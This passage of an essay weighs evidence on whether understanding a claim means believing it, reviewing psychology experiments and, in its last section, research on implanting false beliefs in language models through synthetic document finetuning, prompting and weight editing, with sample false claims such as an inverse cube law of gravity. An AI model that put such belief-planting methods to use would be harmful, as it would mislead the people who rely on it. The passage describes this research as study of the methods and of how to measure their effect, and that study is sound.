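$$P(\text{"true"} \mid \text{true item}) = D\,[\,d + (1-d)\,a_{fb}\,a_{true}\,] + (1-D)\,b\,g_{fb}\,g_{true}$$

For correct answers to false claims, the second formula holds with $1-a_{true}$ and $1-g_{true}$ in place of $a_{true}$ and $g_{true}$.

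This illustration uses invented numbers and leaves out the claims that people fail to recognise. Suppose people recognise 60 percent of claims ($D=.6$), always assume there was a verdict ($a_{fb}=1$) and guess "true" nine times in ten ($a_{true}=.9$). Suppose also that an interruption halves their memory for verdicts, from $d=.6$ to $d=.3$, equally for true and false claims.

| Answer (illustrative) | $d=.6$ | $d=.3$ |
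|---|---|---|
| True claim called true | .58 | .56 |
| False claim called false | .38 | .22 |
| False claim called true | .22 | .38 |

Correct answers fall by 16 points for false claims and 2 points for true ones, even though the calculation includes no Spinozan process. The drop is smaller for true claims because someone who forgets that a claim was true, but guesses "true" anyway, is still correct.

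Guessing can therefore produce the asymmetry that Gilbert and colleagues found, but it is less clear that it did, because the example does not fit their figures very well. With such a strong tendency to guess "true", people would do much better on true claims than on false ones even without an interruption (.58 against .38), whereas the uninterrupted students in 1990 got 55 percent right for both. A weaker tendency narrows that gap but also reduces the asymmetry. With $a_{true}$ at .66, for example, interruption would lower correct answers by 6 points for true claims and 12 for false ones. A constant tendency to guess "true" probably explains only part of the 1990 result, although the experiment was so small that the rest could be due to chance.

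Gilbert replied that students called unseen sentences "false" more often than "true". Nobody can recognise a sentence she has not seen, so this is evidence about $g_{true}$, while the objection is about $a_{true}$. The two need not be equal, and the model fitted Nadarevic and Bell's data significantly worse when they forced the $a$ parameters to equal the $g$ parameters. Still, $a_{true}$ and $g_{true}$ showed a bias in the same direction in each of their two groups, so the evidence from unseen sentences deserves some weight.

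### Memory for verdicts without the guessing

*On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* (Peters, 2017) describes a 2013 experiment in which the psychologists Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder controlled for guessing. People learned statements from three fictitious speakers. Hans always told the truth, Paul never did, and half of what Fritz said was true. Participants who knew this in advance were later equally good at remembering that a statement came from Hans or from Paul, and much worse at remembering that one came from Fritz. If people mark only falsehoods, Hans's statements should have been as unmarked as Fritz's, and participants should have remembered their source no better.

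Peters concludes that people can also stay neutral, as they seem to have done about Fritz. The evidence for this is weaker, because poor memory for Fritz could mean either that people suspended judgement on what he said or that they believed him and forgot who he was.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder repeated Gilbert's procedure and gave people a second task while the verdict was on the screen. According to the summary in *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025), the second task impaired memory for both "true" and "false" verdicts on trivia statements. On nonsense sentences like Gilbert's, it impaired memory for "true" verdicts only. The Spinozan model predicts the opposite, and the strict Cartesian model does not predict this result either. Nadarevic and Bell suggest that people may tag a claim only when the tag is informative. For example, learning that a monishna is a star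 tells a person what the supposed Hopi word means, but learning that a monishna is not a star tells her almost nothing.

In their own experiment, Nadarevic and Bell used claims whose falsity is worth knowing. They showed 208 German speakers 60 advertising claims for invented brands, such as that a jam was made without additives. They asked participants to imagine that a consumer protection institute had checked the claims. A green thumbs-up badge marked a claim as true, a red thumbs-down badge marked it as false, and 12 claims had no badge. One group saw 36 true claims and 12 false ones, and the other saw 12 true and 36 false. Everyone then took a memory test with these 60 claims and 30 new ones.

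| Group | Memory for "true" | Memory for "false" | Memory for "no verdict" | Guessing "true" ($a_{true}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly true claims | .62 | .66 | .26 | .66 |
| Mostly false claims | .61 | .57 | .36 | .26 |

The first three columns are estimates of $d$. To test whether people remembered "true" and "false" equally well, Nadarevic and Bell fitted the model again with the two values forced to be equal in each group. The fit did not get significantly worse ($p = .321$). They chose a sample size that gave a 95 percent chance of detecting a difference of .15, so they could have missed a smaller one. But the Spinozan model predicts a large difference, because if people never tag a claim as true, they should have trouble telling true claims from unchecked ones. Participants remembered about six in ten of the "true" verdicts on claims they recognised.

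The expectation-violation model is no better supported. It predicts that people will remember "false" better when most claims are true, and "true" better when most are false. The estimates differ in the predicted direction by .04 in each group, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The base rates did change how people guessed. With all the estimates put in, the formulas above predict that people in the group with mostly true claims will call about 13 percent of the false claims true and 6 percent of the true claims false. In the other group, the figures are 7 and 19 percent. The second group was worse at recognising false claims and at remembering their verdicts, but its guessing led it to mistake a smaller share of them for true.

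This result is close to one that Gilbert and colleagues said would refute part of their view, in which people who expect falsehoods mistake true claims for false ones. It differs because nobody interrupted these participants, and they may have applied their expectations only when they took the test.

The processing tree also has a limitation that favours the Cartesian side. A Spinozan reader who remembers a claim but finds no "false" tag would take the claim to be true. The model has no parameter for this, so it counts her answer as a guess, which raises $a_{true}$. Both sides would therefore expect a high $a_{true}$ among mostly true claims. The value of .26 in the other group is harder for a Spinozan to explain, because if untagged claims look true, people should not have answered "false" about three times as often as "true".

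### When people can say that they are unsure

If guessing makes people seem credulous, they should seem less credulous when they don't have to guess. Street and Kingstone (2016) tested this in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*. Participants watched silent eight-second clips of people talking about someone they had supposedly met on holiday. After each clip, participants saw the word "Truth" or "Lie", which indicated whether the speaker had been honest. On eight of the 20 trials, a tone sounded soon after the word appeared, and participants had to press a key. Later, they saw a still picture of each speaker and tried to recall which word had followed the clip. One group of 42 could answer only "truth" or "lie", and another group of 39 could also answer "unsure".

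The viewers with two options answered "truth" for 56 percent of the interrupted speakers and 47 percent of the others. Among viewers who could also answer "unsure", the figures were 51 and 48 percent excluding the unsure answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about a tenth of this group's answers were "unsure", but they replaced "truth" answers rather than "lie" answers.

Street and Kingstone conclude that people under load are undecided. If they have to answer anyway, they use what they know about the situation, and since most people are honest most of the time, they usually say "true". Street and Kingstone call this the informed Cartesian account. It would also explain why police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to judge suspects' statements false. An earlier study by Street and Richardson found the same thing without a second task. People who had to judge a clip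 continuously from its start leaned towards "true" early on, and the lean disappeared when they could say they were unsure.

The students in Gilbert's Hopi experiment had a "no information" button as well as "true" and "false", but it was for sentences that had never had a verdict. A student who knew that a verdict had appeared but had forgotten which one had no suitable button to press. This weakens a possible Spinozan reply that the students were not forced to choose between "true" and "false".

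The undisturbed answers are a bigger problem for the informed Cartesian account. Viewers remembered the verdicts poorly, so they must often have been guessing, with or without a tone. Across the whole experiment, they judged 64 percent of the honest speakers and 37 percent of the liars truthful. If people guess "truth" because most people are honest, their undisturbed answers should lean towards truth too, but in the group with two options they did not. Gilbert's undisturbed students showed no lean either. People may use general knowledge only when they have very little else to go on, or the samples may have been too small to show a lean that was there.

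### Surprising verdicts and coloured sentences

Nadarevic and Bell gave people expectations about a whole set of claims, whereas Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, used claims that were individually plausible or implausible. Their 328 participants, all in the United States, studied 36 little-known claims about the laws, customs and features of various countries. These included an implausible truth (a person in France can marry someone who is dead) and a plausible falsehood (Dubai has more skyscrapers than any other city). Each claim appeared for four seconds, followed by "true", "false" or a question mark for a second and a half.

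| Claims | Memory for "true" | Memory for "false" | Guessing "true" ($a_{true}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | .73 | .76 | .54 |
| Implausible | .77 | .62 | .29 |

This time people remembered surprising verdicts better, as the expectation-violation model predicts, but nearly all of the effect came from implausible claims. People were much better at remembering that an implausible claim was true than that it was false. This is hard to reconcile with the Spinozan model, in which people tag only false claims.

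In the raw answers, people correctly labelled plausible claims more often when the claims were true than when they were false. According to the model, this was because they recognised the true claims better and, when they forgot a verdict, tended to guess based on plausibility. Their memory for the verdict "true" was if anything slightly worse than for "false" on these claims, although the raw answers make it look better.

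The expectation-violation model remains uncertain. Expectations about particular claims reliably affected memory for verdicts, but expectations about a whole set of claims did not. In tests of memory for the claims themselves, Nadarevic and Bell found that participants were better at recognising claims with unexpected verdicts. Ford and Nadarevic found the opposite for false claims and cannot explain why.

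Antes and colleagues see some support for the Spinozan view. They gave people a short description of an everyday event, such as friends having dinner together, in which the colour of each sentence showed whether it was true or false. Of the 40 sentences that counted, 30 were in the "true" colour and 10 in the "false" colour, chosen at random for each reader. The two colours were easy to tell apart for some readers and much more similar for others.

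In the first experiment, 198 people had to say which sentences they had read, and they were better at recognising those in the "true" colour. In the second, 248 people also had to say whether each sentence had been true or false. They were much less accurate about false sentences, which they tended to mistake for true ones. Among the wrong answers, the odds that a person had confused "true" with "false", rather than taken the sentence for a new one, were 3.68 times higher for false sentences than for true ones. People were also more confident when they mistook a false sentence for a true one than when they did the reverse.

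Antes and colleagues think this fits the idea that people believe what they read unless they remember a "false" tag. But they also found that similar colours made people worse at remembering both true and false sentences, and did not make them confuse the two more often. They think this finding favours the Cartesian model, and conclude that neither model explains all their results.

They acknowledge that they did not separate memory from guessing, and guessing matters a great deal in this design. Three-quarters of the sentences were true, the same ratio of true to false as in Nadarevic and Bell's first group, whose participants leaned towards guessing "true" and remembered both verdicts about equally well. Readers who noticed that most of the story was in one colour would make the same mistakes without any Spinozan default. The readers' confidence is some evidence against this, since the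 lowest point on the scale was "I guessed", but someone who knows that most of the sentences were true has reason to feel fairly sure of the answer "true".

### Load and background knowledge

Peters argues that the load experiments would not establish their conclusion even if guessing played no part in the results. The Spinozan argument assumes that a system under stress outputs whatever its early stages have already produced. On this assumption, people who accept a claim when they are busy must have accepted it before the load took effect, and less busy people must also accept it at first and then correct themselves. Peters suggests that a single process could both understand and judge claims, staying neutral while it had enough resources and switching to acceptance when the load became too heavy. The load would then cause the acceptance instead of revealing it. Peters applies this to the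 glark experiment as well, because students who have to speed-read are also under pressure.

This is a fair point about what follows from the data, but Peters does not explain why an overloaded process should switch to acceptance rather than rejection. Street and Kingstone's appeal to what people usually expect would explain this. A Spinozan could try to answer Peters by citing evidence from people under no load. Antes's readers had no second task, and Antes and colleagues say that Pantazi et al. also found that people without a second task believed false information by default. But Antes's result may well come from guessing, for the reasons above.

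Peters's second objection is that people can reject claims without effort. The evidence comes from a 2009 version of Gilbert's experiment, in which Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann used claims that people already knew something about. When people had strong knowledge against a claim, such as "Soft soap is edible", a second task during learning did not make them accept it.

People might have accepted the claim at first and then answered the later question from general knowledge. To test this, Richter and colleagues added new claims to the test and varied how much time people had to answer. A shorter deadline hurt answers about new claims, which people had to check on the spot, much more than answers about claims they had seen before. This suggests that people had checked the claims they had seen before while under load.

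Richter and colleagues also flashed three words one at a time, for 300 to 600 milliseconds each, so that the third word completed a true or a false sentence. People only had to judge whether that word was spelled correctly. They were faster and made fewer mistakes when a correctly spelled word completed a true sentence or a misspelled word completed a false one. A false sentence apparently made it harder to say that a word was spelled correctly, even though the task didn't require judging truth.

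These results count against Mandelbaum's version of the theory, in which rejection takes effort and background knowledge doesn't influence the first response. They are weaker evidence against the simpler claim that acceptance comes first, since a reader might accept a sentence for a tenth of a second and then reject it without effort. They fit Spinoza's own view fairly well, since knowing about soap could exclude the idea that it is edible, just as an adult's other ideas exclude the winged horse.

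However, knowledge does not fully protect people from believing false claims. *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno, 2021) cites studies in which repeating a false statement made people believe it more, even when they already knew the correct fact. Fast checking may stop a reader from accepting a false claim outright but still leave the claim slightly more credible than before.

### Remembering a verdict and believing a claim

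A Spinozan can object to most of this research because the theory is about what people believe, while the processing tree measures whether they remember a verdict. The objection relies on a distinction Bongiorno draws between what a person believes and what they report believing, since the report can be wrong. Bongiorno asks what the theory would imply about psychiatric delusions and does not argue that it is true.

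Bongiorno also explains how people could hold contradictory beliefs by keeping them in separate "fragments" that different situations activate. A shopper might remember that the jam had a red badge, and say so when asked, yet reach for it in the shop because she also believes it has no additives.

Remembering a badge is different from disbelieving a claim, as the objection holds. But the objection also weakens the case for the Spinozan model, because the experiments with Hopi words and smiling faces tested memory for verdicts too. Street and Kingstone respond similarly to the suggestion that people who answer "unsure" still believe the claim unconsciously. If answers at a keyboard cannot show what people believe, they argue, then Gilbert's experiments did not show it either.

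This argument is weaker against the crime-report results, because readers recommended a prison sentence and did not have to recall which details were in red. But a distracted reader who had lost track of the colours would recommend the same extra years whether she accepted a false detail as she read it or only when she used it to choose the prison term.

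## The view that the fault lies in memory for source

A woman reads a novel in which Lake Geneva is salty, and months later she tells a friend that the lake is salty. She may have understood the claim and rightly rejected it while reading, then come to believe it only when she remembered it but forgot that it came from a novel. On this third view, the mistake happens at recall, so it is little evidence of what happened while she was reading.

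People can remember a fact but forget how they learned it. Doctors had noticed this problem, known as source amnesia, in some patients with memory disorders before Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) studied it in the laboratory in *Retrieval without Recollection*. Two experimenters read out invented facts about famous and unknown people, then tested the listeners on the facts and on who had stated them.

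### How people work out where a memory came from

Source monitoring means working out where a remembered claim came from, and so how far to trust it. People do it constantly. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the examples of people deciding whether they took their medication or only thought about it, and whether they read about an alien invasion in a tabloid or a news magazine.

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the standard theory in a paper also called *Source Monitoring*. They argue that people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like when they recall it, because memories do not usually come with a label naming their source. Memories of things seen tend to have more colour, sound and sense of place, while memories of things imagined tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining. In Gilbert's library, none of the books would be tagged. Visitors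 would tell a novel from a history by its cover and first few pages, and might get it wrong if the cover had come off.

Suppose the friend asks the novel's reader what it is like to swim in Lake Geneva. Her judgement might go like this:

1. The question brings "Lake Geneva" and "salt water" to mind together.
2. Other details may come with them, such as thirsty characters in a boat or the sofa where she read the book.
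3. She compares these details with what she would expect from different sources. Thirsty characters suggest a novel, whereas a guidebook might have left her with a map, and a visit with the taste of the water.
4. She settles on a source, usually at once and without noticing. If the answer matters, she may also reason about it, for example that she has never been to Geneva.
5. She decides how far to trust the claim, given that source.

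After a few months, the boat and the sofa may no longer come to mind. She has only the idea of a salty lake and a feeling that she has come across it before. Most of what she has read about lakes was true, so she assumes this is true too.

The theory is about recall and is compatible with either model of reading. If it is correct, the fact that people later treat a claim as true does not show that they accepted it when they understood it.

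### Delay and reminders

The two explanations predict different patterns of mistakes. If people accept claims as they understand them, mistakes should appear at once whenever something prevents rejection. If people lose track of sources, attentive readers should make few mistakes at first and more later, and reminding them of the source should eliminate the mistakes.

These predictions only partly separate the two views. A distracted reader may never connect a claim with its source, so the source view also allows for immediate mistakes, including those in Gilbert's interruption experiments. A Spinozan can add that "false" tags fade with time and that a reminder gives people a second chance to reject the claim. The Spinozan view could therefore survive even if the predictions hold, though their failure would count against the source view.

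### Repeated statements

Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, and Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured how this illusory truth effect changes over time. Their participants sorted 64 obscure trivia statements by topic. Half were false, such as "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years". Participants then rated some of these statements and some new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They did so immediately and after a day, a week and a month, with different statements each time. The analysis covered 567 people.

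| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

After a month the effect remained, but it was about four-fifths smaller. As Henderson and colleagues point out, this is the opposite of what we would expect if the effect came from losing source memory. People who forgot that they had read a statement in an experiment should have been more inclined to think they knew it from somewhere reliable. The results fit better with the idea that people mistake familiarity, or ease of reading, for truth, since familiarity and ease both fade. A 2010 meta-analysis also found no growth over time. Effects were about the same size within a day, within a week and after longer delays (0.48, 0.43 and 0.48 standard deviations), although the analysis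 mostly compared different studies with different methods.

However, nobody had told Henderson's participants that any particular statement was false. They had not rejected any statement, so they could not forget their reason for rejecting one. The study shows how quickly familiarity loses its effect, but it doesn't test the case of the novel.

Begg, Anas and Farinacci came closer to that case in 1992. They attributed statements to named men and women, and told participants that one sex was telling the truth and the other was lying. People later rated the liars' statements as less true than the truth-tellers' but still truer than new ones. Begg and colleagues explained this by two separate influences, recollection of the source and familiarity of the statement. Let $r$ be the probability that a person recollects who made a statement, and $f$ the probability that she accepts it because it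 is familiar when she does not. Then

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{truthful source}) = r + (1-r)f$$

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{lying source}) = (1-r)f$$

Recollection and familiarity both favour accepting a statement from a truthful source, but they conflict when the source is lying. In an invented example, if $r$ is .6 and $f$ is .5, people accept 80 percent of the true statements and 20 percent of the lies. If $r$ then falls to .2 and familiarity stays the same, they accept 60 percent of the true statements and 40 percent of the lies. Belief in the lies has doubled, although the calculation does not assume that anyone believed them at the start.

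The equations work much like Nadarevic and Bell's processing tree, with $f$ in place of the tendency to guess "true". That tendency reversed when most of the advertising claims were false, so familiarity doesn't seem to push people towards "true" automatically. People seem to have considered what sort of claims they had been reading, as we would expect from Johnson and colleagues' theory.

### The sleeper effect

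During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured the opinions of American soldiers either five days or nine weeks after they had watched an army propaganda film. The film had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's group called this a sleeper effect, and suggested that the soldiers had at first discounted the film because of its source and had later forgotten the source. In follow-up experiments, messages from trusted sources lost influence over time, while messages from distrusted sources kept theirs or gained a little. But people could still name the distrusted source when asked. Hovland's group therefore proposed instead that people still knew the source but no longer thought of it along with the message.

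Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. They distinguish two sleeper effects. In the absolute effect, people who had a reason to discount a message become more persuaded over time. In the relative effect, their persuasion may only decline more slowly than that of people who trusted the source. Only the absolute effect requires a doubted message to become more persuasive, so it is the one that matters here. It is very small on average, a rise in persuasion of 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, usually over a couple of weeks, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero.

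The rise varied considerably around the average. In one experiment, a message in favour of a four-day working week gained 0.44 standard deviations, while a message about turning at red lights gained nothing. The rise was larger when the arguments and the reason for doubt both had a strong initial effect, when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message. The groups who had a reason to doubt averaged only 27 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably, which helps explain why earlier reviewers concluded the effect did not exist.

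A reason for doubt works differently when it comes before the message, which is some evidence against Mandelbaum's view that caution cannot prevent the initial belief. People who distrust a speaker from the start may never believe the message, so they would have no belief to resurface later. But they may instead have paid less attention to the message, or remembered the reason for doubt longer because it came first.

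In 1953, Kelman and Hovland tested the effect of reminding people who the speaker was. Students heard a talk from a speaker with either a good or a bad reputation, and gave their opinions again three weeks later. By then, the speaker's reputation no longer made much difference. But for students who heard the speaker's introduction again before answering, the original difference came back, as the source view predicts.

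Opinions differ from factual claims, though. A person who remembers a good argument for a four-day week but forgets that someone untrustworthy made it has not necessarily made a mistake. The explanation plausibly extends to factual claims, and *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) uses it to explain why debunked fake news can regain its influence. On this account, people remember the story but no longer connect it with the warning label.

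### What witnesses hear afterwards

Eyewitness research offers a different way to test reminders. In a 1978 experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns, people watched slides of a car accident and then answered questions about it, one of which mentioned a road sign. Of the people whose question mentioned the right sign, 75 percent later picked out the slide they had seen, compared with 41 percent of those whose question mentioned the wrong sign.

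These witnesses had no reason to reject the suggestion, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can understand a claim without accepting it. The witnesses may have thought they had seen the wrong sign, or they may just not have asked themselves how they knew about it. Lindsay and Johnson tested these possibilities in 1989 with a picture and a misleading description of it. People asked only whether each object had been in the picture often said yes to objects that were only in the description. But when people were asked whether they had seen each object, read about it, or both, they made no more such mistakes than people who had read an accurate description.

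So the information about the source was still in memory, and a different question was enough to make people use it. This can't always work, because the information may be gone. In a later study, Lindsay found that when memories of the event and of the suggestions were hard to tell apart, people kept reporting suggested details as things they had seen, even after a warning that the suggestions were wrong.

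### Corrected stories

Corrections often fail even when people have understood them, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) uses a typical example. A news report says that a waterworks was shut down after fish died in the water, and that a company had dumped toxic chemicals. It later says there is no evidence against the company. Readers still tend to agree that the company dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility.

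Experiments usually find this within a single session, so it doesn't depend on a long delay. One explanation, close to the source view, is that the original claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. The other is that the trouble starts earlier, when readers build a picture of the event in which the chemicals explain the dead fish. If they remove the chemicals, they are left with dead fish and no cause. This explains why a correction works better when it supplies another cause.

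Hey and colleagues tested the two explanations on 435 people by varying whether the claim and the correction came from journalists or from less credible bloggers. Readers learned who was speaking either just before each statement or afterwards, but still well before the final questions. The source's credibility affected how much readers continued to rely on the original claim only when they knew the source in advance. If people judged sources at recall, credibility should have mattered just as much when they learned the source afterwards.

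Hey and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone cannot explain the effect, though they also found some effects that the idea of an incomplete picture does not explain. Hey's late readers first got the information after they had made sense of the story, whereas Kelman and Hovland's students were reminded of a speaker they had known about while listening. Perhaps a reminder works only if the source affected how people originally took in the message.

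None of this gives the Spinozan model much support. Readers had no reason to doubt the report when it first blamed the company, and they may have believed it because news reports are usually reliable. Continued influence is therefore evidence about how hard it is to give up a belief, not about whether understanding a claim is enough to produce one.

### Can a warning make people believe the claim?

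If people remember a claim longer than they remember its source, warning them that a claim is false could lead them to believe it later, because each warning repeats the claim. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues tested this in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005) with 32 people aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86. They read health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". They saw half of the claims once and the other half three times, with the verdict each time. Half an hour or three days later, they said whether each claim was true, false or new. The table gives the percentage of false claims that they called true.

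| Participants | Delay | One warning | Three warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Half an hour | 28 | 17 |
| Older | Three days | 28 | 40 |
| Younger | Three days | 24 | 14 |

Three warnings worked better than one for older people after half an hour, but worse after three days. After three days the older group called fewer than 20 percent of the true claims false, so they had not just become confused about the verdicts.

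The reversal is hard for a Spinozan to explain. Three warnings give a person three chances to tag a claim as false, and the half-hour results suggest that the extra chances helped. Tags might fade over three days, but claims with three warnings should still have at least as many tags as claims with one. On the source view, the three presentations made the claim more familiar, and that familiarity outlasted the memory of being told the claim was false.

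The source view also predicts that mistakes will increase over time after a single warning, but the figure stayed at 28 percent. Older people may have forgotten some of those claims completely, since they called more of the old claims "new" after three days. The sample was also small. If half of the older people took each test, the rise from 28 to 40 percent amounts to about 17 answers.

In a second experiment, older people saw some claims twice with question marks before learning on the third viewing that the claims were false. Twenty minutes later, they called 35 percent of these claims true, compared with 24 percent of the false claims they had seen once. Claims that are already familiar seem harder to discredit, even when people are tested soon afterward.

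An unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz attracted more attention. They gave people a flyer that contrasted myths about the flu vaccine with facts. Half an hour later, readers misremembered many of the myths as facts and had a lower opinion of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) warned that corrections that repeat a falsehood can make people more likely to believe it later, and recommended focusing on making the truth easy to take in.

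Later experiments mostly found the opposite. Cameron and colleagues tested the same flyer and found that after a week it had reduced misconceptions more than material that gave only the facts. Swire and colleagues followed people, including older people, for up to three weeks and found that belief in corrected claims always stayed below its original level. The 2005 experiments could not show whether warnings had raised or lowered belief, because they had no comparison group that never saw the claims. Older people called 40 percent of the claims true after three warnings, but they might have called more of them true after none.

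Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, reviewed this dispute and then tested a case where a backfire seemed most likely, in which people first hear of a claim from its correction. Their three online experiments had 1,718 participants. Some saw little-known false claims, each marked with a red cross and the word "FALSE". A week later, they and a comparison group that had seen nothing rated statements that someone who believed the claims would tend to agree with. Higher scores on the 0-to-10 scale mean reasoning more in line with the false claims.

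| Experiment | Never saw the claims | Saw only the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| Second | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| Third, without load | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| Third, under load | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment found a small backfire ($p = .022$), but the second, which had larger groups, did not. In the third, participants had to remember a pattern of dots while they read each correction. The correction lowered belief in the false claims when the pattern was simple, but neither lowered nor raised it when the pattern was complicated. Direct questions about the claims showed no backfire in any of the three experiments. Repeating a falsehood to correct it therefore seems generally safe, although an occasional small backfire remains possible.

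The second experiment also gave the source view some of its best support. People who answered a minute or so after reading the corrections scored 3.65, well below the 5.01 of people who had never seen the claims. After a week, that benefit had disappeared. Direct ratings of belief in the false claims rose from 2.37 to 3.99 over the same week, while ratings of claims marked "TRUE" barely changed (5.56 and 5.71), as one would expect if familiarity makes people more likely to judge a claim true. The results from the indirect questions were less clear, because the effect of the "TRUE" marks also faded. But mistakes about false claims did increase with delay, to about the level of people who knew nothing about them.

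The load result is a problem for the Spinozan model, on which participants with the complicated pattern should have ended up believing the false claims. Such beliefs probably wouldn't have faded by the following week, because in the second experiment, people who had read the same claims with no verdict still scored 5.51 a week later, half a point above those who had never seen them. Participants under load should have scored like these readers, but they scored like people who had never seen the claims. The dots may not have been distracting enough to fully prevent rejection, so it would be worth testing people straight after reading, with a harder second task and the same comparison groups.

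## How to tell whether a model endorses a claim or only represents it

Psychologists have had to judge what people believe from button presses, ratings and recommended prison terms. Researchers who study a language model can ask it the same question thousands of times, in a new conversation each time, and can read its activations while it answers. They still have to decide which answers or activations would show that the model endorses a claim rather than only represents it.

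Repeating a claim is not good evidence that a model endorses it. A model may write "Lake Geneva is a saltwater lake" because it is summarising an article, translating one or playing a part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives the example of a model that states that the Earth orbits the Sun but asserts the opposite when it plays Aristotle. Likewise, failing to repeat a claim is not good evidence of disbelief. Models often decline to discuss recent events because their training data ends too early, and *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that they did so about a fifth of the time even after further training on documents about the event.

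### Questions, tasks and challenges

Slocum and colleagues studied whether a model really believes a false claim implanted in it. They measured "belief depth", or how closely the implanted claim resembles ordinary knowledge when the model uses it, when it is challenged, and in the model's activations. They used 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the claim conflicts with |
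|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before it ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Each claim came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, to settle questions such as whether the Earth's year would change if gravity weakened faster with distance.

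They then compared three ways of getting a claim into Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta:

- Prompting. Another model wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message) that were meant to be as convincing as possible. Slocum and colleagues used whichever worked best.
- Direct weight editing. A method called AlphaEdit changes the weights to replace one association with another, such as 450°F for 350°F as the best temperature for baking a cake.
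- Synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Slocum and colleagues trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents that presupposed the claim, such as news articles and academic papers, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The simplest test is to ask the model about the subject and have another model judge whether the answer fits the false claim or the true one. A model can pass this test without endorsing the false claim. When Slocum and colleagues told Llama in a prompt that a claim was false but that it should pretend otherwise, it did well on direct and multiple-choice questions. The answer to a direct question may also reflect the views of a character the model is playing. According to the forum post *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a model trained on the statement that Qwen3 believes something false acted on the falsehood only when its system prompt called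 it Qwen3.

The belief rate also depends on how researchers count ambiguous answers. Slocum and colleagues left them out, whereas Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, count them in the total. If a model endorsed a claim 40 times, rejected it 10 times and hedged 50 times, the first method would give a belief rate of 80 percent and the second 40 percent. Neither figure shows how often the model hedged, yet hedging is what the Cartesian model predicts from a reader who has understood a claim but not judged it. Studies therefore need to report hedged answers separately, as with the "unsure" answers in Street and Kingstone's experiment with the silent clips.

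Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models used the claims in tasks that did not mention them. A model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F might be asked to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Prompted and SDF models both used the false claims widely, though they used the egregious ones less in practical tasks. Directly edited models used the claims much less. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports rates on practical tasks of nearly 100 percent for SDF with plausible claims and about 25 percent for direct editing.

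These tasks measure something that direct questions don't. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to train models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description. These models did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on the distant tasks.

A model can use a claim in a distant task without endorsing it, because models, like people, can reason from a supposition. If its system prompt states that cakes bake at 450°F, it may write that number into an oven's code because it infers that its employer wants it. If the model uses 450°F when its prompt contains nothing about ovens, that is stronger evidence of endorsement, since nobody has asked it to suppose anything.

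Challenging a model is meant to reveal whether it is only pretending to believe a claim. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) mostly kept their claims under these challenges, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. Models given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it, as did the model that was only pretending to believe it.

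Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken six claims implanted by SDF in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim during its reasoning at most about 10 percent of the time. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still answered 450°F. But different kinds of challenge can give different results for the same model. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

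Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" the prompted claims are false because it abandons them when challenged. But it may have accepted them until then, just as a tourist can believe what a guide says about the salty lake and change her mind when a chemist objects. Since acceptance can be brief, a challenge tests how firmly a model holds a claim, not whether it ever accepted it. The result also depends on how readily the model gives in to any challenge. Challenging claims the model learned in the ordinary way would show how much of the effect comes from this general tendency.

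### Crediting a source

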